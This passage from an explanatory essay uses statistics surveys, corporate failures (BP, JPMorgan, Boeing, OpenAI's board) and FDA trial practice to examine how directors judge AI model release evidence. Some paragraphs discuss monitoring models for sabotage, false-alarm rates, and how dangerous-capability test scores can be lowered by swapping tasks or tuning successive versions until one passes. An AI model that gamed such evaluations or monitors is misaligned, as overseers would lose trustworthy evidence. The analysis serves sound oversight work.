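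British members of parliament did better on an easier question. In Masters, *Behind the numbers*, a statistician reports two surveys that each asked about 100 MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses. In 2011, 40% correctly answered 25%, and in the winter of 2021–22, 52% did. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* adds that 32% of MPs in the later survey answered 50%. Members of the public did worse than MPs. The society's *Heads or tails?* (2022) found that only a quarter of 2,001 British adults got the answer right.

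A harder question was about a test for a virus. One in 1,000 people without the virus test positive, and you have just tested positive. What is the probability that you have it? MPs could choose 99.9%, 99%, 1%, 0.01%, "not enough information to know" or "don't know". Only 16% correctly chose "not enough information", slightly below the 20% expected from picking at random among the first five answers. Masters explains that the probability also depends on how common the virus is and how often the test misses it.

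The same question arises when a company monitors its models for sabotage. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million responses. If ten responses involved real sabotage and the monitor caught them all, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A director told that the false-alarm rate was 0.1% might assume that nearly every alarm was real and demand a delay that the evidence did not justify.

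### Does confidence indicate skill?

The evidence suggests that a board would choose poorly if it relied on whichever members feel comfortable with numbers. The Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?* reports that about 75% of the MPs in the 2011 survey felt confident with numbers, nearly twice the proportion who answered the coin question correctly. In the Dutch survey, researchers' ratings of their own statistical experience had almost no correlation with their scores (0.04).

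Chief financial officers are the corporate group closest to board members that researchers have tested on uncertainty, and some later become directors. *Managerial Recalibrations*, by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, builds on a survey that Ben-David, Graham and Harvey published in 2013. The survey asked chief financial officers for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. The return fell within their ranges only 36% of the time. Forecasting the stock market is different from reading a test result, but both require a sense of how wrong an estimate can be. A finance chief who is used to ranges that are too narrow may see nothing wrong with one in a safety report.

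Recent surveys of directors mostly cover what their boards do about AI. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) reports a survey of 211 directors by the National Association of Corporate Directors. About 62% said their boards set aside agenda time for AI, but only about a quarter had added AI oversight to a committee's charter, and 21% had audited where their companies used AI. In a survey by the software company Diligent, cited in Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026), 22% of public company directors reported a formal board policy on AI governance or oversight. A Deloitte executive told Bloomberg that the knowledge gap on boards was "significant".

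These figures show how much attention boards give to AI, but they don't measure understanding. A board that discusses AI every month may never have asked how many trials were behind a result. The surveys also cover companies in general, most of which buy AI tools. Their boards worry mainly about returns on investment, data security and regulation, not about whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid. Directors of AI developers probably know more about the technology, but that knowledge is no better a guide to their statistical skill than experience was for the Dutch researchers.

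The NACD guide does give some advice that would help with safety evaluations. It lists "multiple pilots are running without predetermined success thresholds" as a warning sign, and a board could be equally wary of a safety evaluation with no fixed standard for failure. It also warns of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. That could easily happen if a company's managers chose which statistics the directors saw.

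*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that most local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt inadequately informed about AI. The surveys are several years old and may not represent federal officials, who are more likely to review frontier models. Feeling uninformed may be safer than being wrongly confident, because it gives officials a reason to ask for help.

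### Which mistakes would affect a release?

People in many groups give too little weight to how precise a result is, and they treat matters of degree as yes or no. Either error can lead a board to release a model it should have held back.

If a model's true success rate at an attack has risen from 12% to 18%, a comparison with 100 trials per model will usually find no statistically significant increase. A director who takes this to mean that the rate has not increased will be wrong. A director who gives sample size as little weight as the Brazilian officials did may also accept 14 successes in 100 attempts almost as readily as 56 in 400, although only the larger test shows that the model's success rate is below a 20% threshold.

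The most serious mistake for a release decision is probably the one the doctors made. Directors could understand an interval perfectly and still not ask whether the test measured what a determined attacker could do. None of these studies tested whether people think to ask how hard the testers tried, although even a very precise result can be badly misleading if the testers used little computing power.

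## What happened at companies whose boards misjudged technical risk?

The experiments on doctors and mayors left out much of what a real board has, including staff, paid advisers, months of meetings and a legal duty to pay attention. Inquiries into corporate failures show what directors did with those advantages. A board that misjudged a technical risk may have misunderstood a figure, received a wrong one or received none, and a course in statistics would help only with the first of these problems.

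Known disasters can show how oversight fails but not how often, because they are a biased sample. If a board reads a worrying figure correctly and shuts down a plant, there is usually no inquiry, so nobody can count such boards. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings easier to spot than they were at the time.

### BP: an accurate figure about the wrong danger

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP appointed an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety oversight at its five US refineries. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, had urged BP to do so.

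*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and faulty equipment, which can cause an explosion. BP's personal injury rates had improved significantly, and the company took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The panel concluded that relying on injury rates in this way gave BP "a false sense of confidence".

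The injury rates could be accurate despite that finding, because they mostly counted common accidents, which a company can reduce with handrails and seat belts while its pipes corrode. AI companies could make a similar mistake with refusal rates. A model that refuses nearly all everyday harmful requests may still give dangerous help to the rare user who knows how to ask for it.

Counting explosions would not have helped much either, because they are rare. Baker and colleagues warned that time without a process accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well. Suppose a company runs five refineries for ten years, or 50 refinery-years, without an explosion. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 6% per refinery per year, which would give the company roughly a one in four chance of at least one explosion in any given year.

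It is harder to establish how much of the mistake was the board's own. The panel found that BP's directors had monitored process safety using information from management, and that the refineries' actual performance differed substantially from the company's view of it. The panel's terms of reference barred it from assigning blame for past events, so it did not determine what each director believed. Most likely, the directors misunderstood an accurate figure, as did the managers who gave it to them. The directors also had reasons for doubt that required no statistics, since two other fatal incidents had occurred at Texas City in 2004.

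The panel also examined four refineries other than Texas City, where the explosion happened, so its work partly avoids the problem of studying only disasters. It found significant problems with process safety culture at all five. Such weaknesses can therefore persist for years without a catastrophe, which is one reason a board may not notice them.

The CSB called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to use new safety indicators. The confusion between personal safety and process safety continued after the inquiry. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was under contract to BP, exploded and killed 11 people. Earlier that day, visiting managers had congratulated the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

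### JPMorgan: a risk figure that halved overnight

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades in London.

The bank controlled such trading partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. JPMorgan's version covered one day at a 95% confidence level, so if a portfolio's VaR was $132 million, the bank expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so two portfolios with the same VaR can lose very different amounts on their worst days. Bank regulators check VaR models by counting the days on which losses exceed the estimate.

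In January 2012, the value at risk (VaR) of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office rose enough to push the whole bank over its VaR limit. Executives raised the limit temporarily, and the office switched to a new model. The switch cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The trades were no safer, but the office was back under its limit, and its traders made the positions larger.

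Part of the reduction came from a mistake in a spreadsheet. JPMorgan Chase's own task force found that staff had to copy data into the new model by hand, and that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the spreadsheet would show a change of about 9% instead of 18%, so prices looked about half as volatile as they were. In April, the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter, without disclosing that the model had changed. In May, it returned to the old model and revised the average to $129 million.

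Other figures did indicate the danger. Early in 2012, another of the bank's risk measures estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as garbage. The result was a reason to investigate, although its closeness to the final loss is partly luck because the measure described an extreme case and was not a forecast. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that the London office also broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of the year.

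The board's Risk Policy Committee seems to have known little of this. A review by a committee of the bank's own directors concluded that management had not told the Risk Policy Committee about the portfolio's risks in time. The reviewers had an interest in clearing their colleagues, but their finding fits the Senate's account, in which senior executives also missed or played down the warnings. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that investigators had concluded the bank tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public.

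Critics complained that the committee lacked expertise. It had three members: the president of a natural history museum, the chief executive of the manufacturer Honeywell, and an investor who had last worked on Wall Street more than 25 years earlier. A former trader might have asked for more detail about the Chief Investment Office. But even an expert director could not have found the faulty formula from a quarterly average, and nobody showed the committee the limit breaches, so it can't have misread them.

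The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had less of an excuse. It had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan, and the bank had sent it reports that showed the limit breaches. Its officials told the Senate that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. They had accurate figures and the skill to read them, but hadn't given them enough attention.

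An AI company could halve a reported risk in the same way, by replacing the hardest tasks in a hacking test or changing how it marks partial successes. If the success rate dropped from 24% to 12%, directors who saw only the new score might attribute the drop to the model or its safeguards. To check whether they were right, the company would have to run the old test on the new model as well, much as JPMorgan could have reported VaR from both models for a few months.

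### What the law requires of directors

JPMorgan, Boeing and OpenAI are all Delaware corporations, as is Anthropic. Delaware law requires directors to oversee a company's risks, but not to judge them correctly. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to them, and then pay attention to what it reports. Directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, which means consciously disregarding their responsibilities, so even gross negligence isn't a breach.

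For years, shareholders who sued directors for poor oversight almost never won. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them more hope. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015, recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. The court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's holding that bad faith can be inferred if a board has made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business. Food safety was such an issue for Blue Bell because it made only ice cream.

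Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. They must reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. A board that releases a model on the advice of a well-qualified evaluator would therefore usually have a good defence, even if the evaluator had made a statistical error.

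That protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a rail-car company, approved its sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The finance chief had calculated a price range of $55 to $65, but to find out whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth. Like BP's injury rate, the range did not measure what the board needed to know. The directors did not ask how he had arrived at it. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and ruled that the presentation did not count as a report they could rely on. Delaware soon changed its law to let companies protect directors from paying damages for such carelessness.

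### Boeing: no channel, then hundreds of pages

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, allowed the main claim to proceed.

Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and did not require managers to report safety problems to it routinely. They said the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk and that, after the first crash, the directors relied on the chief executive's account and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. If this is accurate, the directors had arranged to receive almost no safety figures, so the problem was not that they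 misread them.

At this stage, courts accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true only to decide whether the claim deserves a trial. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the ruling rested on a partial record. The parties settled for $237.5 million and a set of reforms, so neither account was tested at trial.

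The regulator, by contrast, had a figure: in December 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. Officials had told pilots how to respond to the fault and may have thought this made the short-term risk acceptable. Here too, the people with the statistic had the expertise to understand it but still made a poor decision.

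The settlement required most of the board changes a governance expert would ask for, including at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and an independent Aerospace Safety Committee that received regular reports. Then, in January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back.

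Shareholders sued Boeing's board again and lost. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board that discussed safety at every meeting and a committee of experts that met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders listed 95 pages of reports that they considered warnings. Zurn judged that these were mostly general risks that managers were already working on, or problems unrelated to the missing bolts. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) stresses that the court examined the board's conduct and did not assume that an accident proved an error.

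Some of the figures in the ruling would have been hard for anyone to interpret. In June 2023, the committee saw a slide reporting a "2.4% Increase in Rework % since 2022". Rework is the repair of earlier defects. If it had previously made up 10% of the work, the new share could be 12.4% or 10.24%, depending on whether the increase was in percentage points or per cent. The first increase is ten times the second. The rest of the slide may have made clear which was meant, but a director who wasn't sure would have had to ask.

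Another report said that Boeing deliberately left objects in aircraft to check whether inspectors would find them. This was a good test, equivalent to a positive control in a laboratory. A director could have asked what share of the planted objects the inspectors found. Without knowing that share, the director could not tell whether a fall in reported debris meant cleaner aircraft or less careful inspections.

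The board had gone from seeing almost no safety figures to seeing a very large number, but none of these reports would have revealed the missing bolts. The workers who opened the panel left no record of it, so no inspection followed. Boeing's annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned regulators' letters and formal actions, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew these concerned records of removed parts.

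### OpenAI: disputed accounts of what the board knew

The evidence about OpenAI is more limited, because the company published only a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Most of the detail comes from former directors, who have an interest in defending their decision to dismiss him.

One of the directors, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had not known in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which in her view made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working.

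According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner that the review had found safety concerns did not lead to the dismissal, and that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. Neither reply shows whether the directors received accurate information about safety, because a board misinformed about safety could still dismiss a chief executive for other reasons.

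If the former directors are right, they received a wrong answer about GPT-4 and no notice of ChatGPT. Neither complaint involves statistics. A board can interpret a confidence interval only once it knows that a test took place and has an honest account of the result.

### Is it enough to get advice and ask hard questions?

These cases seem to support the view that directors need not understand statistics. On this view, a board should hire advisers who don't depend on management, give them access to the evidence and question them hard. Directors already approve bridges, drugs and mergers without checking the engineering, chemistry or valuation, and the law protects them when they rely on competent experts. They contribute independence and the authority to stop a project, and studying standard errors would take time from the work that only they can do.

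Training directors might not help much, since experience helped the Dutch researchers so little. Colleagues may also defer to a director with a little training instead of calling in a specialist.

JPMorgan is probably the best example for the view that boards can question technical risk without statistical training. No director could have found the faulty formula, though an outside modeller with access to the spreadsheets could have. But anyone could have asked whether the risk fell because the bank sold something or because it changed the model. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors needed a regular safety report far more than they needed training in probability. Toner's request for paperwork exposed a false statement and required no calculation.

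BP fits the argument less well. Its directors had accurate figures showing a falling injury rate and no obvious reason to doubt them, and the managers who might have corrected them also assumed that the rate reflected the risk of explosions. An independent adviser could have explained the difference between personal and process safety, as the Baker panel eventually did. But a board hires an adviser on a subject only if it suspects a problem there, so someone would first have had to question what the injury rate measured.

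The second Boeing case is even harder to reconcile with the argument, because the company had already adopted most of the recommended practices. Its safety committee was independent and expert, and it met often. A defender of the argument could reply that the directors still asked the wrong questions or, more reasonably, that no board can prevent every factory error. One missing set of bolts doesn't prove that oversight was poor. But if a board can follow good procedures and still miss a serious risk, those procedures are weak evidence that it understands the company's risks.

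Independent advice also failed at JPMorgan, where the resident examiners came from outside the bank, had access to its reports and knew how to read them. A board that relies on advisers like these still has to judge whether they looked in the right place, so it needs some idea of what the figures cover.

The argument is therefore right only about calculation. Directors can leave the arithmetic to others, but they need some sense of what a figure measures to ask a hard question about it or recognise an evasive answer. A director can reasonably accept an adviser's word that the invented company's 14% score and its interval are correct, but will miss the elicitation gap without also asking about the token budget.

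The law gives directors little reason to go that far. Zurn distinguished the risk of breaking the law, which a board may not knowingly accept, from business risk, which courts leave almost entirely to the board's judgement. A capability threshold that a company sets for itself is probably a business risk unless a statute makes it binding. Directors who met regularly, received reports on dangerous capabilities and misread them in good faith would face little risk from a *Caremark* claim. The minutes that protected Boeing's directors recorded what they had received and discussed, and the court did not need to ask whether they had understood it.

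## How do drug trials handle the problem, and where has that failed?

Directors who decide whether to release an AI model mostly depend on the company's own account of its results. Drug regulators have spent about sixty years trying to reduce this kind of dependence. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, several groups examine the evidence, and some of them include statisticians who can see the data. The official who signs the approval doesn't need to be a good statistician because they can ask people who have checked the numbers.

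### Who checks what

The company developing a drug, called the sponsor, first writes a protocol, which sets out how the trial will run, and a statistical analysis plan. These documents specify the main outcome (such as deaths within a year), the number of patients and the method of analysis. Pre-specification means fixing these choices, and the decision rule, before anyone sees the results. This prevents a sponsor that measures ten outcomes from picking the most flattering one and presenting it as the purpose of the trial.

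Some trials can change partway through, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that sponsors decide in advance how many times they will analyse the data, what they might change as a result, and what rule they will use to decide. Regulators and drug makers drafted this guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Until they finalise it, the FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) still applies.

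While the trial runs, a data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. Most members are doctors who know the disease or people who know how trials work. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace guidance from 2006, recommends that a statistician sit on the committee as a voting member. A second, non-voting statistician prepares the analyses and needs enough time and access to the data to answer the members' questions.

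The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, but they should have no other financial ties to it or to its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. Before the first interim analysis, the members agree to a written charter that sets out the committee's questions and the criteria for stopping the trial early. They compare the drug and placebo groups in a closed session without the sponsor, because managers who knew their drug was falling behind might run the rest of the trial differently. At AI companies, by contrast, staff see every score as it comes in, and the independent directors see a selection later.

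Monitoring committees also have weaknesses. FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent, and the sponsor can reject the committee's advice. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 committee members, most of whom had received no formal training for the role. One statistician recalled that members in the early 1970s had time to teach one another, but thought there were now too many trials for that. The sample is small. Since 18 of the 22 had studied medicine or statistics, they mainly lacked preparation for serving on a committee.

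After the trial, the sponsor gives the FDA its analysis and the data on each patient. The agency's statisticians repeat the main calculation, try other reasonable methods, and check whether the result depends on how the sponsor treated patients who dropped out. With similar data on the invented test of ten computer networks, a reviewer would soon notice that all three break-ins were on one network. This work requires a lot of skilled staff, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still short of people after a large number left in 2025.

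For some drugs, the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who usually meet in public and take a nonbinding vote. Finally, an official signs the decision. According to a June 2026 FDA memo, the director of one of the agency's clinical offices or a deputy signs for drugs with a new active ingredient, and a division head signs for most other applications. The Associated Press reports that review scientists and their immediate supervisors, rather than political appointees, have nearly always made these decisions.

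### Looking at the data more than once

A committee that checks a trial several times has several chances to mistake luck for a real effect. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With two equally spaced looks at the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. With five looks it is about 14%, and with ten about 19%.

Five unrelated tests would give at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of the time. The figure for five looks is lower, at 14%, because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones. The correlation between the results at looks j and k is √(j/k), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth looks, so a trial that seems unremarkable at the fourth will probably seem so at the fifth. Statisticians calculate the 14% from these correlations or estimate it by simulation.

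Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used correction in 1979 that requires very strong evidence at the first look and less as data accumulate. With five looks, the result at look k must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from zero, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

Suppose a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks, and the committee compares two equal groups each time another 40 patients have had a heart attack. If the drug does nothing, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group.

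| Heart attacks so far | Split that stops the trial if every look uses the 5% level | Split that stops it under O'Brien-Fleming | O'Brien-Fleming limit on the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 35 to 5 | 0.000005 |
| 80 | 49 to 31 | 55 to 25 | 0.0013 |
| 120 | 71 to 49 | 75 to 45 | 0.008 |
| 160 | 93 to 67 | 95 to 65 | 0.023 |
| 200 | 114 to 86 | 115 to 85 | 0.041 |

Under O'Brien-Fleming, the gap between the groups must reach 30 heart attacks at every look. The required number of standard errors falls as the trial goes on, but the standard error of the gap grows at the same pace, so the required gap stays the same. A gap of 30 is extraordinary among 40 heart attacks but fairly modest among 200. By the last look, the correction makes almost no difference, since the trial needs a split of 115 to 85 instead of 114 to 86.

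Interim looks also require few extra patients. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs trials, gives the example of a 200-patient trial with about 83% power. Adding interim looks often reduces power by 1% to 3%, which the sponsor can offset by raising the maximum to 220 patients. Many such trials stop well before the maximum.

Stopping a trial early also distorts the estimate of the drug's effect. Trials are most likely to stop when their results happen to be extreme, so those that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect. The ICH draft therefore calls for special methods for estimating the effect as well as testing for it. It warns that changing the sample size in response to interim results can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change.

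The FDA usually lets a committee stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, even though repeated checks for harm also increase the chance of a false alarm. A board could reasonably apply the same rule to an AI model and require less evidence to delay a release than to approve one.

### Testing one version after another

An AI company can run into the same problem by testing successive versions of a model and releasing the first that passes. Suppose each version takes the earlier test with a 20% threshold, which a model passes if it succeeds in 13 or fewer of 100 attempts. A version whose true success rate is exactly 20% has a 4.7% chance of passing. If the company tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.953⁵, or 21%. This is higher than the 14% for the drug trial because each version makes a fresh set of attempts, while successive looks at a trial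 share data.

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries don't fit this case, because each version has its own data and perhaps its own true rate. The company can instead use the Bonferroni correction, which limits each of the five tests to a 1% error rate. A version would then pass with at most 10 successes instead of 13, and the overall chance of a false clearance would fall to about 3%. But a safe version with a true rate of 10% would pass only 58% of the time, down from 88%. Restoring that 88% would take about 170 attempts per version.

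A later version may pass because the developers made it safer, or because they adjusted it until it did well on those particular tasks. Drug makers separate these possibilities by experimenting with doses in early trials and then confirming the chosen dose in new patients. An AI company could do the same by reserving a set of tasks for the final test and hiding the scores from the developers until then. A director who hears that a model passed should ask how many earlier versions failed.

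### Vioxx: an explanation that nobody had tested

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, to see whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems. Patients taking Vioxx had about half as many, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those taking naproxen. If the two drugs carried the same risk of heart attack, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 650 trials.

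Merck said that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx was harmless to the heart. VIGOR couldn't test this because it had no placebo group, but anyone could check whether it was plausible with simple arithmetic. For Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The 95% interval for the ratio of the heart attack rate on Vioxx to the rate on naproxen runs from roughly 1.7 to 15, and even at the low end naproxen would have had to prevent about 40%.

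According to records that emerged in later lawsuits, VIGOR's monitoring committee learned in November 1999, while the trial was still running, that 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen. The committee considered the trend worrying but the numbers small, and let the trial continue. A split of 79 to 41 would have crossed even the O'Brien-Fleming boundary for 120 events in the table, although VIGOR had no such boundary for heart problems.

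The *New England Journal of Medicine* article of November 2000 left out three of the 20 heart attacks, which made the result look slightly better. They were missing because Merck had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. When later criticised, Merck said it had chosen the date in advance. The journal's editors still objected because the different dates favoured the drug, and pre-specification gives little protection if the plan itself is biased.

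The FDA had the full count by early 2001, and its advisers discussed it that February. In September, the agency rebuked Merck for playing down the risk in its promotion, but the drug's label carried no warning about the heart attacks until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial in which 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

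The people who handled VIGOR could do the calculations. They erred partly in judgement, by accepting a convenient explanation without asking how strong naproxen's effect would have to be to account for the results. Merck also had a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, and the evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed. An AI company could make a similar mistake if a new model broke into twice as many networks as the old one and staff argued that the old model had been unusually cautious. A director could ask how cautious the old model would have had to be to account for the difference, and whether anyone had tested that explanation.

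### Aduhelm: a change of question

The FDA's decision on Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, was more deliberate. Biogen stopped two identical trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analysed a larger dataset and found that their results conflicted. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.69. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo.

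Biogen argued that ENGAGE had failed because fewer of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough. Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, objected that this explanation relied on unplanned analyses and that ENGAGE's failure undermined the positive result in EMERGE. He found no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease. A simple average of the two trials gives a benefit of 0.18 points with an interval that just includes zero, which supports his caution. The agency's clinical reviewers, however, considered EMERGE highly persuasive.

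In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June through its accelerated approval programme, which lets it rely on a drug's effect on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aduhelm clearly reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, and the agency accepted this reduction as the surrogate. It had not asked the committee to vote on this argument, and three members resigned in protest. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

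The officials who approved Aduhelm already understood the statistical problem, which their own reviewer had set out in writing. They decided that another kind of evidence was enough. Some patients and doctors agreed, since the disease is fatal and had few treatments. More statistical training would not have changed the outcome. An AI company would be doing something similar if its model failed a hacking test and executives approved the release because a different score had improved. The board would need to see the original criterion to notice the change.

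### How often does the FDA depart from its advisers?

Aduhelm was unusual, because the FDA's decisions usually match its advisers' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's eventual decisions matched 88% of the votes that could be compared. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found a similar figure, 85%, for 88 meetings. One of Daval's co-authors, Aaron Kesselheim, was among the advisers who resigned over Aduhelm, but the counts come from public records.

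When the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it was mostly to approve drugs they had opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a positive vote and 20 of the 60 that received a negative one. The second figure exaggerates how often the FDA overruled its advisers, because the median wait for approval after a negative vote was 700 days, and new evidence may have appeared in that time. Within a year of the vote, the agency had approved only 8 of 66 drugs that its advisers opposed. But it rarely called a committee back to consider the new evidence.

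A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the advice influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may simply have predicted decisions the agency was going to make anyway, or that the agency may have organised meetings to favour the result it wanted. The rate also leaves out decisions made without advisers, and the FDA consults them less than it used to. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval dropped from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained in 2026 that the agency had been avoiding public advisory meetings.

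### When officials overrule the reviewers

In September 2025, Hylton Joffe, an FDA office director, approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome despite reviewers' objections. The genetic disease affects about 150 people in the United States. BioSpace reports that the approval rested on a study of ten patients whose knee strength improved. Reviewers objected that the study had no placebo group, so it couldn't show that the drug caused the improvement. In another trial, patients on placebo had improved about as much in a walking test as those on the drug.

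Joffe had some support from an advisory committee, which had voted 10 to 6 in favour of the drug in 2024. One member who voted yes, a paediatrician, found it untenable to deny patients a medicine that might help. That is a judgement about how much uncertainty to accept when a disease is deadly and too rare for a large trial. Someone who understands the statistics can make that judgement, and a senior official should make it openly.

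The other dispute concerned Tzield, a drug that its maker, Sanofi, wanted to sell for children and adults recently diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. The reviewers wanted to approve it for children aged 8 to 17. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, objected at three meetings of a council of senior officials that voted on applications in a fast-track programme. Staff reviewers had no vote in that programme, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track*. Høeg thought the drug's risks, including cancer and a reactivated virus, outweighed its benefits. In April 2026, she told the reviewers that she could not approve it, and the agency missed its deadline so that it could hold an advisory meeting.

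Høeg left the FDA in May. Her successor, Michael Davis, read eight statistical, clinical and safety reviews and supported the team's unanimous recommendation to approve the drug. He cancelled the advisory meeting, and the agency approved it. Davis wrote in his memo that Høeg had left no written review of the safety findings or of the specialists' conclusions, one of which she had requested, and that the authority to sign the decision belonged to the division's director or deputy. The memo is not a neutral account, because Davis was explaining why he had reversed her decision. But without Høeg's reasons, nobody can tell whether she misread the evidence or weighed it differently.

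Officials who overrule reviewers can still leave a record of their reasons. When the FDA limited Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine to older and high-risk people in 2025, Vinay Prasad wrote a memo disagreeing with the career reviewers, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*. Critics could then argue with his reasons. The agency appears to have since paused its programme for faster reviews, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

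### What carries over to AI testing

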